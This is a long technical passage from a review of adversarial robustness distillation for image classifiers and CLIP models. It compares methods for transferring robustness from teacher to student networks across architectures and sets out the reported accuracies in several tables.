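Networks of different design tend to fail under different attacks. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, measured this for 69 ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy. For each pair, they counted how often an attack made against one network also fooled the other, and estimated which of 13 design features best explained the counts. The basic type of network mattered most, but so did, to a lesser extent, the first layer, which turns pixels into features. Depth-wise convolutions, which need little computation and are used in networks designed for phones, such as MobileNetV2, made little difference. However, when Hwang and colleagues grouped the networks by shared weak points, a transformer with 32-pixel patches was grouped with convolutional networks rather than with the transformers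 that use 16-pixel patches.

These classifiers had standard training, but adversarial training may make networks more alike. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with different convolutional architectures ignore largely the same changes to an image. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tests the broader claim that all robust networks for a task become nearly the same. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar internal features, but on CIFAR-10 the trend was inconsistent. The networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less as robustness rose.

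Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer brought the predictions closer. This could be a problem for distillation, because soft labels are the output of that layer. Matching gradients or internal features might transfer more of what robust networks share.

### Matching input gradients

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, ran an early test across architectures. They added a term to the loss of ordinary distillation:

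$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y,S(x))-\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y,T(x))\big\|_2.$$

This penalises any difference between how the student's loss and the teacher's loss respond to small changes in the image. The gradient has one number per pixel value whatever the network looks like inside, so the comparison works for any two architectures that take the same image. It also requires no attacks during training. (IGDM later matched a similar quantity without computing the teacher's gradients.)

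The table shows some of their ImageNet results under AutoAttack, on 1,000 test images. The perturbation budget is 0.003 for pixel values from 0 to 1, or about 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget.

| Teacher | Student | Teacher, robust (%) | Student, robust (%) | Student, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ResNet-18 | – | 0.4 | 68.7 |
| ViT-S/16, ordinary training | ResNet-18 | 6.0 | 25.0 | 60.0 |
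| ViT-L/16, ordinary training | ResNet-18 | 8.5 | 19.1 | 65.9 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 42.5 | 31.9 | 54.2 |
| none | ViT-S/16 | – | 6.0 | 77.6 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | ViT-S/16 | 42.5 | 32.6 | 77.7 |

The robust convolutional teacher made a transformer about as robust as a convolutional student, a ResNet-18, and the transformer lost no clean accuracy. The comparison is uneven because the transformer was already trained, while the ResNet-18 started from scratch. Still, the difference in architecture evidently didn't prevent robustness from transferring.

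The two students of ordinary transformers are harder to interpret because both are more robust than their teachers, so they can't simply have copied the teachers' robustness. More likely, the extra term smooths the student. If the teacher's gradients are small, matching them shrinks the student's own. Penalising large gradients without any teacher would test this. An ordinary convolutional teacher would be another useful control. Shao and colleagues tried only transformers as non-robust teachers on ImageNet, so the results don't show that the transformer architecture contributed anything.

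The gains also fade quickly as the attack grows. At a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255, the ResNet-50 teacher keeps 30.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while its ResNet-18 student keeps only 3.9% and its transformer student 1.1%. Shao and colleagues prove that a student that matches its teacher perfectly is at least as robust, but only for networks that are linear throughout the budget. Outside the region where a network is linear, its gradient on a clean image doesn't describe its behavior.

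On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, a MobileNetV2 student trained to match the gradients of a WRN teacher reached 17.81% accuracy under PGD-20. Adding attacks to its training raised this to 27.50%, still far below the 46.90% that Goldblum and colleagues obtained for the same network with adversarial training alone. Part of the shortfall comes from the loss, which put half its weight on the true labels of clean images to preserve clean accuracy.

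### Different layer designs

When a student learns to copy its teacher's outputs under attack, differences in layer design between convolutional networks seem to matter little. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) reports RSLAD results for two students of a WRN-34-10. On CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, ResNet-50 scored 52.6% with both RSLAD and TRADES. MobileNetV3, which is much smaller and differs more from the teacher, scored 50.5% with RSLAD and 48.6% with TRADES. On CIFAR-100, RSLAD improved the two students by 0.7 and 1.5 points respectively. These are single results, but they are evidence against the idea that a mismatched student benefits less.

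Layer design matters more when the student has to match the teacher's internal features. *MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) transferred robustness this way without any attacks during training. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a set of channels, each responding to one kind of pattern across the picture. MixACM records only the strongest response in each channel, scales the resulting vector to length 1, and trains the student to match the teacher's vector at the end of each block of layers. The training images are blends of two pictures, a technique called mixup.

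If the student has fewer channels than the teacher, the method shortens the teacher's list by taking the maximum over neighbouring entries. For example, a teacher's list of 3, 0, 4, 0 becomes 3, 4 for a student with two channels, or 0.6, 0.8 after scaling. This conversion is crude because neighbouring channels may be unrelated, but it worked better than the alternatives. With a WRN-28-10 teacher and a student half as wide, robust accuracy was 48.75% with the maximum, 42.01% with the average and 23.51% with a learned linear layer.

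Recording less about each channel also helped when the networks differed. MixACM beat full feature matching by 0.5 points when teacher and student had the same width, by 3.8 points when the student was half as wide, and by 5.3 points when the student was both narrower and shallower. This suggests that a student should have to copy less detail from a teacher whose architecture is less like its own.

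There are limits, however. The next table gives accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 for students of a WRN-28-10.

| Student | Parameters, compared with teacher | Adversarial training, no teacher (%) | MixACM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 100% | 49.23 | 54.05 |
| WRN-16-10 | 47% | 47.55 | 48.09 |
| WRN-28-5 | 25% | 47.74 | 48.75 |
| WRN-10-10 | 20% | 44.41 | 6.54 |
| WRN-16-5 | 12% | 48.11 | 36.95 |
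| WRN-28-1 | 1% | 48.27 | 8.67 |

The number of parameters alone can't explain why WRN-10-10 collapses, since WRN-16-5 has fewer and does much better. WRN-10-10 can be robust, because adversarial training gives it 44.41%. But it probably can't reproduce in its one residual block per stage what the teacher computes in four. Awais and colleagues also suspect its depth, and they attribute the failure of the narrowest networks partly to the channel conversion. A student that never trains on attacks has no other source of robustness when the matching fails.

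MixACM hasn't been used across the larger architectural difference between convolutional networks and transformers. Its students share their teachers' design, including the activation function. A plain vision transformer has no stages that shrink the image, so an experimenter would have to decide which of its layers correspond to which convolutional blocks.

### Teachers of different kinds

Using both a transformer and a convolutional network as teachers might give the student the strengths of both. *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (Deng, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) tests this on CIFAR-100 with a method called DARHT. The ResNet-18 student has a separate set of outputs for each teacher, trained to match that teacher's logits on a mixture of clean and attacked images. All the teachers in the table had adversarial training. Robust accuracy is measured under Auto-PGD,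 the gradient attack that AutoAttack builds on.

| Teachers | Student, clean (%) | Student, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| two WRN-70 | 63.6 | 20.1 |
| two ViT-B/32 | 63.8 | 21.0 |
| one of each | 65.4 | 22.9 |
| two of each | 67.1 | 24.3 |

The two transformers taught this convolutional student at least as well as the two convolutional networks did. This is some of the best evidence that a difference in architecture does little harm, although Deng and colleagues don't report the teachers' robustness, so the transformers may have been better teachers. The mixed pair, with one teacher of each type, did about 2 points better than either matched pair.

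Deng and colleagues attribute this to weak points that the teachers don't share. In a separate test, 39.58% of the attacks that fooled the student of a mixed pair also transferred to its teachers, compared with 46.48% for two ResNet-164 teachers and 49.81% for two transformers. But the teacher sets in their comparison of student robustness differed in more than architecture. The two transformers had no adversarial training, and the two ResNets classified over 99% of the student's training images correctly. Deng and colleagues suggest that such accurate teachers may have made the student overfit, which fits the evidence on confident teachers.

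DARHT's advantage over older methods also depends on the measure. Its main reported gains are in the average of clean and robust accuracy. Under Auto-PGD alone, RSLAD with a single WRN-70 teacher reached 30.52%, while DARHT with that teacher and a transformer reached 24.70%, though its clean accuracy was 9 points higher. Because the two results differ in method as well as teachers, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a transformer.

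### A CLIP teacher with no adversarial training

OpenAI's CLIP model has one network for images and another for text. It classifies a picture by comparing it with descriptions such as "This is a photo of a cat", so it can handle classes it wasn't specifically trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) found in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* that an ordinary CLIP model keeps most of its accuracy on images altered to fool a CLIP model of another architecture. Even at an attack strength of 8/255, models that weren't the target kept at least 75% of their accuracy on unaltered images.

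They call this proxy robustness, but it isn't robustness in the usual sense. When an attacker directly targets a CLIP model that uses a ViT-B/32 image network, the model's average accuracy over 16 datasets falls from 59.88% to 17.38%, with a budget of only 1/255. The model withstands the other attacks because they were made for a different network.

Fu and colleagues attack the student, a ViT-B/32 CLIP, and give the same attacked image to the teacher, a frozen ViT-B/16 CLIP. The student learns to match the teacher's output, which is useful because it is still mostly correct. They fine-tune the student for ten epochs on Tiny-ImageNet and test it on that dataset and 15 others. The table gives averages over all 16, with robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 1/255. PMG is an earlier fine-tuning method that uses the original CLIP as a guide.

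| Student | Robust (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 17.38 | 59.88 |
| PMG | 29.95 | 55.18 |
| Transfer from ViT-B/16 | 38.06 | 52.31 |
| Transfer with added protection | 35.16 | 57.75 |

Transfer alone lowers clean accuracy by 7.6 points, because the student adapts to Tiny-ImageNet and loses some of its zero-shot ability. To limit this, Fu and colleagues first train a copy of the student at a low learning rate, with the teacher's outputs on clean images as targets. They then mix that copy's parameters into the student at each epoch of the main training. This recovers most of the lost accuracy but lowers robustness by about 3 points. These figures are averages, and results vary widely by dataset. Clean accuracy rises by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 but falls by 15.6 on Flowers102, a dataset of flower species.

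Ten-step PGD greatly overstates the student's robustness. The student's average fell from 35.16% under that attack to 11.43% under a test described as AutoAttack, even though the test used only AutoAttack's two versions of PGD and left out FAB and Square Attack. The student still did better than PMG, at 5.58%, and the original CLIP, at 1.74%.

Fu and colleagues also tried an "adaptive" attack that uses the gradients of both student and teacher. The student scored 42.48%, higher than under the plain attack, so the adaptive attack is weaker. An attacker has no reason to fool the teacher, since only the student is in use. Full AutoAttack against the student alone would be a better test.

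The experiment also shows why attacks matter in training. A student that copied the same teacher on only clean images had 11.72% robust accuracy, less than CLIP without fine-tuning. Goldblum and colleagues similarly found on CIFAR-10 that a non-robust teacher's student became robust only when its training included attacks. The CLIP teacher seems to supply good labels for attacked images, and the student becomes robust by training on those images.

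A more robust teacher didn't generally help here either. When Fu and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned the teacher on Tiny-ImageNet before distillation, the student's robust accuracy rose from 31.30% to 51.88% on that dataset but fell on all nine others they report. The architecture stayed the same, so it can't explain the declines. They probably occurred because the teacher had lost some of its own zero-shot ability.

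### Why resistance to the student's attacks helps in one case and not the other

In Fu and colleagues' CLIP study, a teacher is useful because the student's attacks don't fool it. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung found that the weakest students had teachers whose outputs barely changed under those students' attacks. Both findings can hold because the studies use different measures. Fu and colleagues count how often the teacher still ranks the correct class first, whereas Lee and Chung measure how its probabilities shift. A teacher can resist an attack by the first measure and still count as responsive by the second.

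The perturbation budgets also differ. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* showed that the choice of teacher made little difference on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The main CLIP experiments used 1/255, where even a teacher that does great harm at 8/255 might look harmless.

The student's starting point and training length probably matter too. The CIFAR-10 students began with random parameters and trained for 200 epochs, long enough to overfit late in training. The CLIP student was already a good classifier and trained for only ten epochs, so it had less time to memorise hard images. CLIP may also be less certain about the training images than a network trained on CIFAR-10 for hundreds of epochs, but Fu and colleagues don't report the entropy of its predictions.

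Fu and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture may not be the key to CLIP's resistance. They attacked two convolutional classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG16, and tested the resulting images on other convolutional classifiers. Accuracy fell from 84–93% to 6–16%. They suggest that training on images and text together makes CLIP models differ more from one another. Since all the classifiers in this test were convolutional, it doesn't rule out an effect of pairing a convolutional network with a transformer.

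A teacher that resists attacks made against the student does not guarantee a robust student either. ALIGN, an image-and-text model like CLIP, loses less than 1 point of accuracy on the Stanford Cars dataset under attacks made against CLIP. Yet a CLIP student taught by ALIGN reached only 8.66% robust accuracy on that dataset.

An experimenter could check whether any conflict remains by measuring both Lee and Chung's share of transferable images and the teachers' entropy for several CLIP teachers, then repeating the distillation at 8/255. A second experiment could give the ViT-B/16 teacher only clean images while still training the student on attacked ones. If the student did equally well, the benefit would come from the teacher being a better classifier rather than from its robustness.

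### Untested pairings

None of these studies isolates the effect of architecture at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The most informative missing experiment would use RSLAD to distill a single adversarially trained transformer into a convolutional student, then test the student with full AutoAttack. Deng and colleagues come close, but they use two teachers at a time and a weaker test. The reverse experiment, with a robust convolutional teacher and a transformer student trained on adversarial examples, is also missing. Shao and colleagues matched gradients on clean ImageNet images instead. For CLIP models, *MMT-ARD* (2025) reports that two ViT-L/14 teachers improved a ResNet-101 student's robust accuracy by 2.52 points, but it doesn't compare them with convolutional teachers.

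A fair test would use a convolutional and a transformer teacher, and have each train one student of each kind. The teachers should have similar AutoAttack accuracy, entropy and training data, and the students should be similar in size. If both students did better with the same teacher, that teacher would simply be the better one. The results would be clear evidence that a mismatch in architecture does harm only if each student did best with the teacher of its own kind.

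## Trials of methods designed to improve the transfer

Researchers have proposed many losses and attacks to help robustness transfer from teacher to student. Each is based on a guess about what goes wrong in the transfer, so trials of the method also test the guess. Ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a method and retrain the student, are especially useful for this.

### Teachers that are unreliable on the student's attacks

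IAD is based on the assumption that a teacher becomes less reliable as the student's attacks get harder, so it relies more on the student's own output on clean images when the teacher assigns the true class a low probability. It is otherwise the same as ARD, so comparing the two shows the effect of this change. Averaged over the 15 teachers that Lee and Chung tested, robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 45.18% for IAD's students and 45.25% for ARD's. Li and colleagues reproduced both methods with a single teacher on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using two student architectures. IAD's results ranged from 0.61 points below ARD's to 0.38 points above.

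The premise doesn't hold for the teachers that do the most harm. The WRN-28-10 with 63.38% robust accuracy correctly classifies more than 99% of the training images under the student's attack. When this teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.99, IAD gives the student's own output a weight of only 0.001, so the method is almost identical to ARD. Lee and Chung also tried correcting this teacher's mistakes by swapping the probabilities of the true class and the top-ranked class wherever the teacher ranked a wrong class first. The student's robust accuracy fell from 50.35% to 50.07%, so mistaken labels can't be what was limiting the student's robustness.

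PeerAiD, which Jaewon Jung and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the fixed teacher with a peer network that keeps training on the student's adversarial examples as it labels them. In the reproduction by Li and colleagues, PeerAiD gave a ResNet-18 student 50.25% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.01% for ARD, which uses a fixed teacher, 51.49% for RSLAD and 52.02% for AdaAD. On CIFAR-100, PeerAiD reached 27.97%, above ARD's 26.42% and about the same as RSLAD's 28.00%. A specialised peer can evidently replace a robust teacher, but these results give little reason to think that the teacher's unreliability is the main obstacle. They also can't show whether a more robust teacher is better, because PeerAiD doesn't use a pretrained teacher.

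### Looser matching of the teacher's outputs

Yin, Xiao and colleagues, in *Adversarial Distillation Based on Slack Matching and Attribution Region Alignment*, argue that the KL divergence is too strict. When teacher and student differ a lot, they say, a student that tries to match every probability fits the teacher's noise. Their method, SmaraAD, asks only that the student rank the classes in the same order as the teacher. It maximises the Spearman rank correlation,

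$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of classes and $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks that student and teacher give class $i$. Suppose the student swaps the teacher's top two classes out of ten. Two of the differences are then 1 and the rest are 0, so $\rho$ falls from 1 to 0.988. Swapping the two least likely classes costs exactly the same, although only the first swap changes the student's answer.

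Ranks change in jumps, so Yin and colleagues approximate them with a steep but smooth function. With their setting, the approximation has almost no gradient once two probabilities differ by more than about 0.01, so the ranking loss as printed can't easily correct a student that is confidently wrong.

SmaraAD has another loss term that penalises differences between the student's and the teacher's class activation maps, which mark the parts of the picture that contribute most to a network's decision. In the ablation, the student was most robust with both terms, but the results appear only as a plot.

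The ranking loss also discards the teacher's confidence. A teacher that gives "cat" a probability of 0.991 and one that gives it 0.60 provide the same target if they rank the classes alike. Any benefit of SmaraAD may therefore arise because it ignores overconfidence, not because exact matching is harmful in general. Keeping the KL divergence and raising the teacher's temperature would help to separate these explanations.

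The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 students. SmaraAD++ is a variant that also accounts for the teacher's reliability.

| Method | Student of a 55.34% teacher (%) | Student of a 59.87% teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 50.49 | 49.95 |
| AdaAD | 51.99 | 51.41 |
| SmaraAD | 52.36 | 52.66 |
| SmaraAD++ | 52.88 | 53.40 |

With the older methods, the more robust teacher produces a slightly weaker student. With SmaraAD, it produces the stronger one, and Yin and colleagues report the same upward trend across five teachers whose robust accuracy ranges from 51.72% to 59.64%. But the changes behind the reversal in the table are 0.3 to 0.6 points, and the results have no error bars. Their distilled ResNet-18 students also keep 72% to 78% accuracy under a single-step attack, which is odd because Lee and Chung measured only 52% to 63% for such students. The AutoAttack results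 are in the usual range.

### Matching statistics across many images

Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Distillation by Reducing the Student-Teacher Variance Gap*, look for the problem in a network's internal features. They measure how much the features vary from image to image, on clean images and on attacked ones, and call the difference between the two measurements the variance gap. This differs from adversarial variance, which compares students trained on different data. The variance gap was wider for an RSLAD student than for its teacher, and robust accuracy fell almost linearly as the gap widened.

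That correlation is weak evidence of a cause. Each network's points come from attacks with budgets from 2/255 to 12/255, and a stronger attack would both distort the features more and fool the network more often. Dong and colleagues also cite a theorem that bounds the gap between a model's error on its training data and its true error, where the bound depends on feature variance. They reason that equal variances on clean and attacked images should bring the gaps for the two kinds of image closer together. But equal variances only make the upper bounds equal, and the gaps themselves could still differ widely.

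Their method, STARSHIP, adds three terms to a loss that matches the teacher on clean and attacked images:

- The covariance term makes the student's features vary together across images as the teacher's do.
- The Gram term compares the predictions for every pair of images in a batch, and trains the student to find the same pairs similar as the teacher does.
- The internal term makes the student's statistics on attacked images resemble its own statistics on clean ones.

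With a WRN-28-10 teacher that has 61.03% robust accuracy, adding these terms one at a time raised a ResNet-18 student's robust accuracy from 51.27% to 52.43%, then 53.12%, then 53.78%. Ada-STARSHIP, a variant that attacks the student the way AdaAD does, reached 54.47%, compared with 52.36% for AdaAD itself.

The terms evidently help, but much of the gain depends on how STARSHIP measures the distance between two matrices. With the simplest measure, the sum of squared differences, the student reached only 52.10%. The final method's measure gives more weight to directions in which the features vary little, and this choice alone accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 points gained. A student may therefore need to copy the teacher's minor patterns of variation specifically, rather than just narrow the variance gap.

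Dong and colleagues also tried less robust teachers. With STARSHIP, a ResNet-18 student reached 52.42% robust accuracy from a ResNet-18 teacher at 48.90%, and 53.78% from the WRN-28-10 teacher at 61.03%. The more robust teacher did produce a more robust student, but a 12-point increase in the teacher's robustness raised the student's by only 1.4 points.

One trial used a vision transformer with 49.66% robust accuracy to teach a ResNet-18, a pairing that the studies of architecture left out. With RSLAD, the student reached 49.74% robust accuracy, compared with 50.78% for the student of the slightly less robust ResNet-18 teacher. With ARD, AdaAD and STARSHIP, the two teachers' students were within 0.4 points of each other. In this case, a mismatch in architecture seems to lower the student's robust accuracy by about a point at most.

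### A separate teacher for clean images

Another possible cause of poor transfer is that a single teacher has to guide the student on both clean and attacked images. A robust network usually classifies clean images less accurately than an ordinary one, so it may be a poor guide to them. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) adds an ordinary teacher for clean images and keeps the robust teacher for attacked ones. Its method builds on one that matches internal features as well as outputs, and in the "joint" version the student matches the features of both teachers.

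On CIFAR-10, adding the second teacher to the robust one raised the clean accuracy of a student similar in design to ResNet-18 from 83.25% to 84.02%, but left its robust accuracy almost unchanged (51.81% with the robust teacher alone and 51.89% with both). When Takahashi and colleagues let the balance between the teachers adjust automatically during training, clean accuracy rose to 86.77% but robust accuracy fell to 47.14%.

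Takahashi and colleagues' test of student size slightly supports the idea of a capacity gap. Compared with the single-teacher method, joint distillation lowered robust accuracy by about 0.7 points for students with 1 million and 5 million parameters. For students with 11 million and 21 million, the difference was under 0.2 points. They conclude that a larger student can handle more information. However, the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, and the test involved copying two teachers at once rather than copying a more robust one.

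### Giving confident labels less weight

Of these methods, only Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD) has a published test with the teachers that do the most harm. Lee and Chung designed it after linking those teachers' failure to confident labels and a shortage of transferable images. Checking whether an image is transferable requires an extra attack on the teacher, which is expensive during training. SAAD avoids this by weighting each image by the entropy of the teacher's output under the student's attack:

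$$L_{\text{SAAD}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,L_{\text{AD}}(x_i,\delta_i),\qquad w_i=H\big(T(x_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

Here $L_{\text{AD}}$ is the loss of AdaAD with IGDM, and $N$ is the number of images. In the earlier example of two labels for a cat, the uncertain label had an entropy of 1.37 and the confident one 0.07, so an image with the uncertain label would count about 19 times as much.

Images with confident labels can still teach the student about clean pictures. A variant called SAAD-C uses them by adding

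$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1-\frac{w_i}{\ln C}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x_i)\parallel S(x_i)\big),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\beta$ sets the strength of the term. The factor in brackets is 0.97 for the confident label and 0.41 for the uncertain one.

The next table gives the students' AutoAttack accuracy. IGDM is the best earlier method in every row.

| Dataset and teacher | Student | IGDM (%) | SAAD (%) | SAAD-C (%) |
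|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 73.71% | ResNet-18 | 44.94 | 50.34 | 50.14 |
| CIFAR-10, 63.38% | ResNet-18 | 44.76 | 50.35 | 49.72 |
| CIFAR-10, 57.71% (LTD) | ResNet-18 | 52.55 | 52.69 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 73.71% | MobileNetV2 | 43.57 | 49.88 | 49.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 63.38% | MobileNetV2 | 44.83 | 48.29 | 48.08 |
| CIFAR-100, 42.66% | ResNet-18 | 24.81 | 27.58 | 27.21 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 31.30% | ResNet-18 variant | 22.52 | 23.42 | 22.69 |

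For ResNet-18, SAAD raises the student of the 73.71% teacher by 5.4 points, to almost 4 points above a network trained with TRADES and no teacher (46.46%). With the LTD teacher, SAAD gains only 0.14 points. The confidence explanation predicts this pattern, because a teacher that is uncertain about most images gives them similar weights, so the method changes little.

SAAD-C recovers some clean accuracy. With the 63.38% teacher and $\beta=0.2$, clean accuracy rises from 83.69% to 86.39%, while robust accuracy falls by 0.6 points. $\beta$ needs careful tuning, since robust accuracy drops to 47.02% at $\beta=0.25$ and 42.65% at $\beta=0.3$.

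Lee and Chung also tried weighting by the teacher's entropy on clean images. Students of the 73.71% and 63.38% teachers reached 48.11% and 47.85%, over 2 points lower than when the weights used the teacher's entropy under attack. The teacher's response to the student's attack must therefore contain useful information beyond its general confidence.

SmaraAD++ does the opposite, giving uncertain images less weight, and Yin and colleagues report that it beats SmaraAD by 0.1 to 0.7 points on CIFAR-10. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because SmaraAD++ also adds a reliability weight like IAD's and a loss on the true labels, and either could explain the gain. Testing both weightings with the same loss and teacher would show whether uncertain images should get more or less weight.

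### How much of the gain comes from weight averaging

SAAD also uses stochastic weight averaging, which averages the student's parameters across epochs from epoch 95 onwards to produce the final student. Averaging reduces late overfitting with or without the entropy weights. Lee and Chung measured its effect by adding it to the earlier methods, using the 63.38% teacher and a ResNet-18 student.

| Method | Without averaging (%) | With averaging (%) |
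|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.79 | 46.12 |
| IAD | 40.70 | 46.10 |
| RSLAD | 40.57 | 46.60 |
| AKD | 40.95 | 46.04 |
| AdaAD | 43.27 | 46.19 |
| IGDM | 44.76 | 48.18 |
| SAAD | – | 50.35 |

Averaging alone improves IGDM by 3.4 points, which is about three fifths of the gap between IGDM and SAAD. The other 2.2 points come from the entropy weights and a faster version of the attack, which estimates the teacher's response from a single gradient instead of computing it at every step. The faster attack also lets SAAD train about four times as fast as IGDM, though ARD is nearly four times faster than SAAD.

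Averaging adds more than 5 points for four of the earlier methods, which brings this teacher's students about level with TRADES. But the TRADES figure doesn't include averaging, so it's still unclear whether training with this teacher would beat training without one if both used averaging.

The weights may also help by making regularisation relatively stronger, whichever images they favour. They are entropies, and this teacher's average entropy is only 0.198 even on the images that small networks can't learn. Multiplying the loss by such small numbers shrinks its gradients, while weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, keeps its full strength. Giving every image the same weight, equal to the average entropy, would show how much this matters. Without that control, the 2.2 points are an upper estimate of the benefit of favouring uncertain images.

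### A target that is at least as confident

Li and colleagues, who published CGARD in October 2026, started from a nearly opposite idea. They argue that other methods neglect nearby images on which the teacher does especially well.

CGARD searches for two altered images within the perturbation budget, $x_S$ for the student and $x_T$ for the teacher. The search makes the student's output on $x_S$ and the teacher's output on $x_T$ as different as possible. It accepts a new $x_T$ only if the teacher gives the true class at least as much probability there as on the clean image. The student then minimises

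$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x_T)\parallel S(x_S)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x_S)\parallel S(x_S)\big),$$

with $\alpha=0.7$.

The teacher is a WRN-34-10 with 54.33% robust accuracy, and its ResNet-18 student reaches 52.46%. With either half of the loss alone, the student reaches 51.8%, slightly less than AdaAD's 52.02%. Choosing $x_T$ first and then searching for $x_S$, instead of adjusting them together, gives 51.01%. These results support searching jointly and combining both targets, but the full method beats AdaAD by only 0.44 points. Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so chance could explain that difference.

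If confidence causes overfitting, a target at least as confident as the teacher's clean prediction should be harmful. It did no visible harm here, perhaps because the teacher is not very confident, or because the other term in the loss has more than twice the weight. With the 73.71% teacher, the label at $x_T$ might be almost a hard label. CGARD is therefore worth testing with very robust teachers, which Li and colleagues didn't include.

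### Repaired students compared across teachers

Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, in *Robust Distillation via Untargeted and Targeted Intermediate Adversarial Samples*, suppose that students miss useful information because they are trained only on the end point of each attack. Their method, DARWIN, also trains the student on the intermediate steps and on targeted attacks, which steer an image towards a chosen class. With a teacher that scored 52.55%, the intermediate steps raised a ResNet-18 student from 50.66% to 51.70%, and adding the targeted attacks raised it to 52.24%.

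The table below sorts the results for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 by the teacher's robustness. RSLAD is the common point of comparison because all of these papers include it.

| Method | Teacher (%) | Student with RSLAD (%) | Student with the new method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARWIN | 52.55 | 51.19 | 52.24 |
| CGARD | 54.33 | 51.49 | 52.46 |
| SAAD | 57.71 | 50.58 | 52.69 |
| SmaraAD++ | 59.87 | 49.95 | 53.40 |
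| Ada-STARSHIP | 61.03 | 51.36 | 54.47 |
| SAAD | 63.38 | 40.57 | 50.35 |
| SAAD | 73.71 | 44.42 | 50.34 |

No method in the table makes the most robust teacher the best one. SAAD comes closest to a proper test, because Lee and Chung ran it with three CIFAR-10 teachers in the same laboratory. Even with SAAD, the student of the 57.71% teacher is 2.35 points more robust than the student of the 73.71% teacher. Changing the teacher also works better than improving the method, since plain IGDM with the smaller LTD network as teacher (56.94%) produces a student at 53.45%. Lee and Chung argue that engineers often can't choose their teacher and rarely know in advance whether it is a good one. SAAD is a sensible default in that situation.

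Comparisons between laboratories are less reliable. CGARD's student beats SAAD's student of the 73.71% teacher by 2.1 points, although CGARD's teacher is 19 points less robust. But Li and colleagues train for 300 epochs and don't say which checkpoint they report. Lee and Chung train for 200 epochs and report the averaged final network. Yin and colleagues also train for 200 epochs, but use larger batches and cut the learning rate later. Such choices can easily change a result by a point or more.

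The RSLAD column also shows a problem with testing a method on only one modest teacher. The five teachers up to 61.03% all give RSLAD students between 49.9% and 51.5%, so none of them was failing badly. If a new loss adds 1 to 3 points with one of these teachers, it improves distillation from a good teacher, but the result doesn't test whether it would fix distillation from a bad one. The gain in one case is a poor guide to the gain in the other. SAAD beats IGDM by 0.14 points with one teacher and by 5.4 with another.

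Trials with several modestly robust teachers are more informative. SmaraAD and STARSHIP both produced better students from better teachers, as a method that improves transfer should, but their most robust teachers reach only 59.87% and 61.03% robust accuracy. To test whether the trend continues, both methods would need to be run with the 73.71% teacher, using weight averaging and the same training schedule for every method.

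The most robust ResNet-18 in these papers came from one of the weakest teachers. Dong and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with 48.90% robust accuracy to teach another ResNet-18, and added a million synthetic images to the student's training set. The student reached 56.41% with a version of DARWIN that needs no true labels, and 53.41% with plain ARD. In the STARSHIP experiments, ARD reached only 51.04% with a million synthetic images and the 61.03% teacher. The two sets of experiments may differ in other ways, although their ARD results with the ResNet-18 teacher and no extra images are identical. Here, more training data for the student improved its robustness more than 12 extra points of robustness in its teacher did.

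## Tests on vision-language and language models

The comparisons of many robust teachers all use small images. Lee and Chung used nothing larger than Tiny-ImageNet. Lee and colleagues, who developed IGDM, compared several RobustBench teachers on CIFAR-100 and found that AdaAD clearly beat older methods when the teacher was strong but barely beat them when it was weak. No published experiment appears to have trained the same student from several adversarially trained teachers on full ImageNet. The likely reason is the amount of computation required, since ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and each image, at the size networks usually process, has about 50 times as many pixels.

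Shao and colleagues come closest to testing this. They distilled ImageNet students from two transformers with ordinary training and a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. The ResNet-50 produced the most robust ResNet-18 student. But only one of these three teachers was adversarially trained, so the experiment can't show whether student robustness stops rising once teachers are already robust.

More recent work on images still tends to be small in scale. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains students to be provably robust and reports results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Its CIFAR-10 teacher had almost no provable robustness at a perturbation size of 2/255, but the student reached 65.08%. A student can therefore gain a kind of robustness that its teacher lacks if the student's own training adds it.

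### Two teachers for CLIP

*MMT-ARD* trains on full ImageNet, with CLIP models as teachers and students. Both teachers use the large ViT-L/14 image network. One, an ordinary CLIP model, guides the student on clean images, and the other, which has been adversarially fine-tuned, guides it on attacked images.

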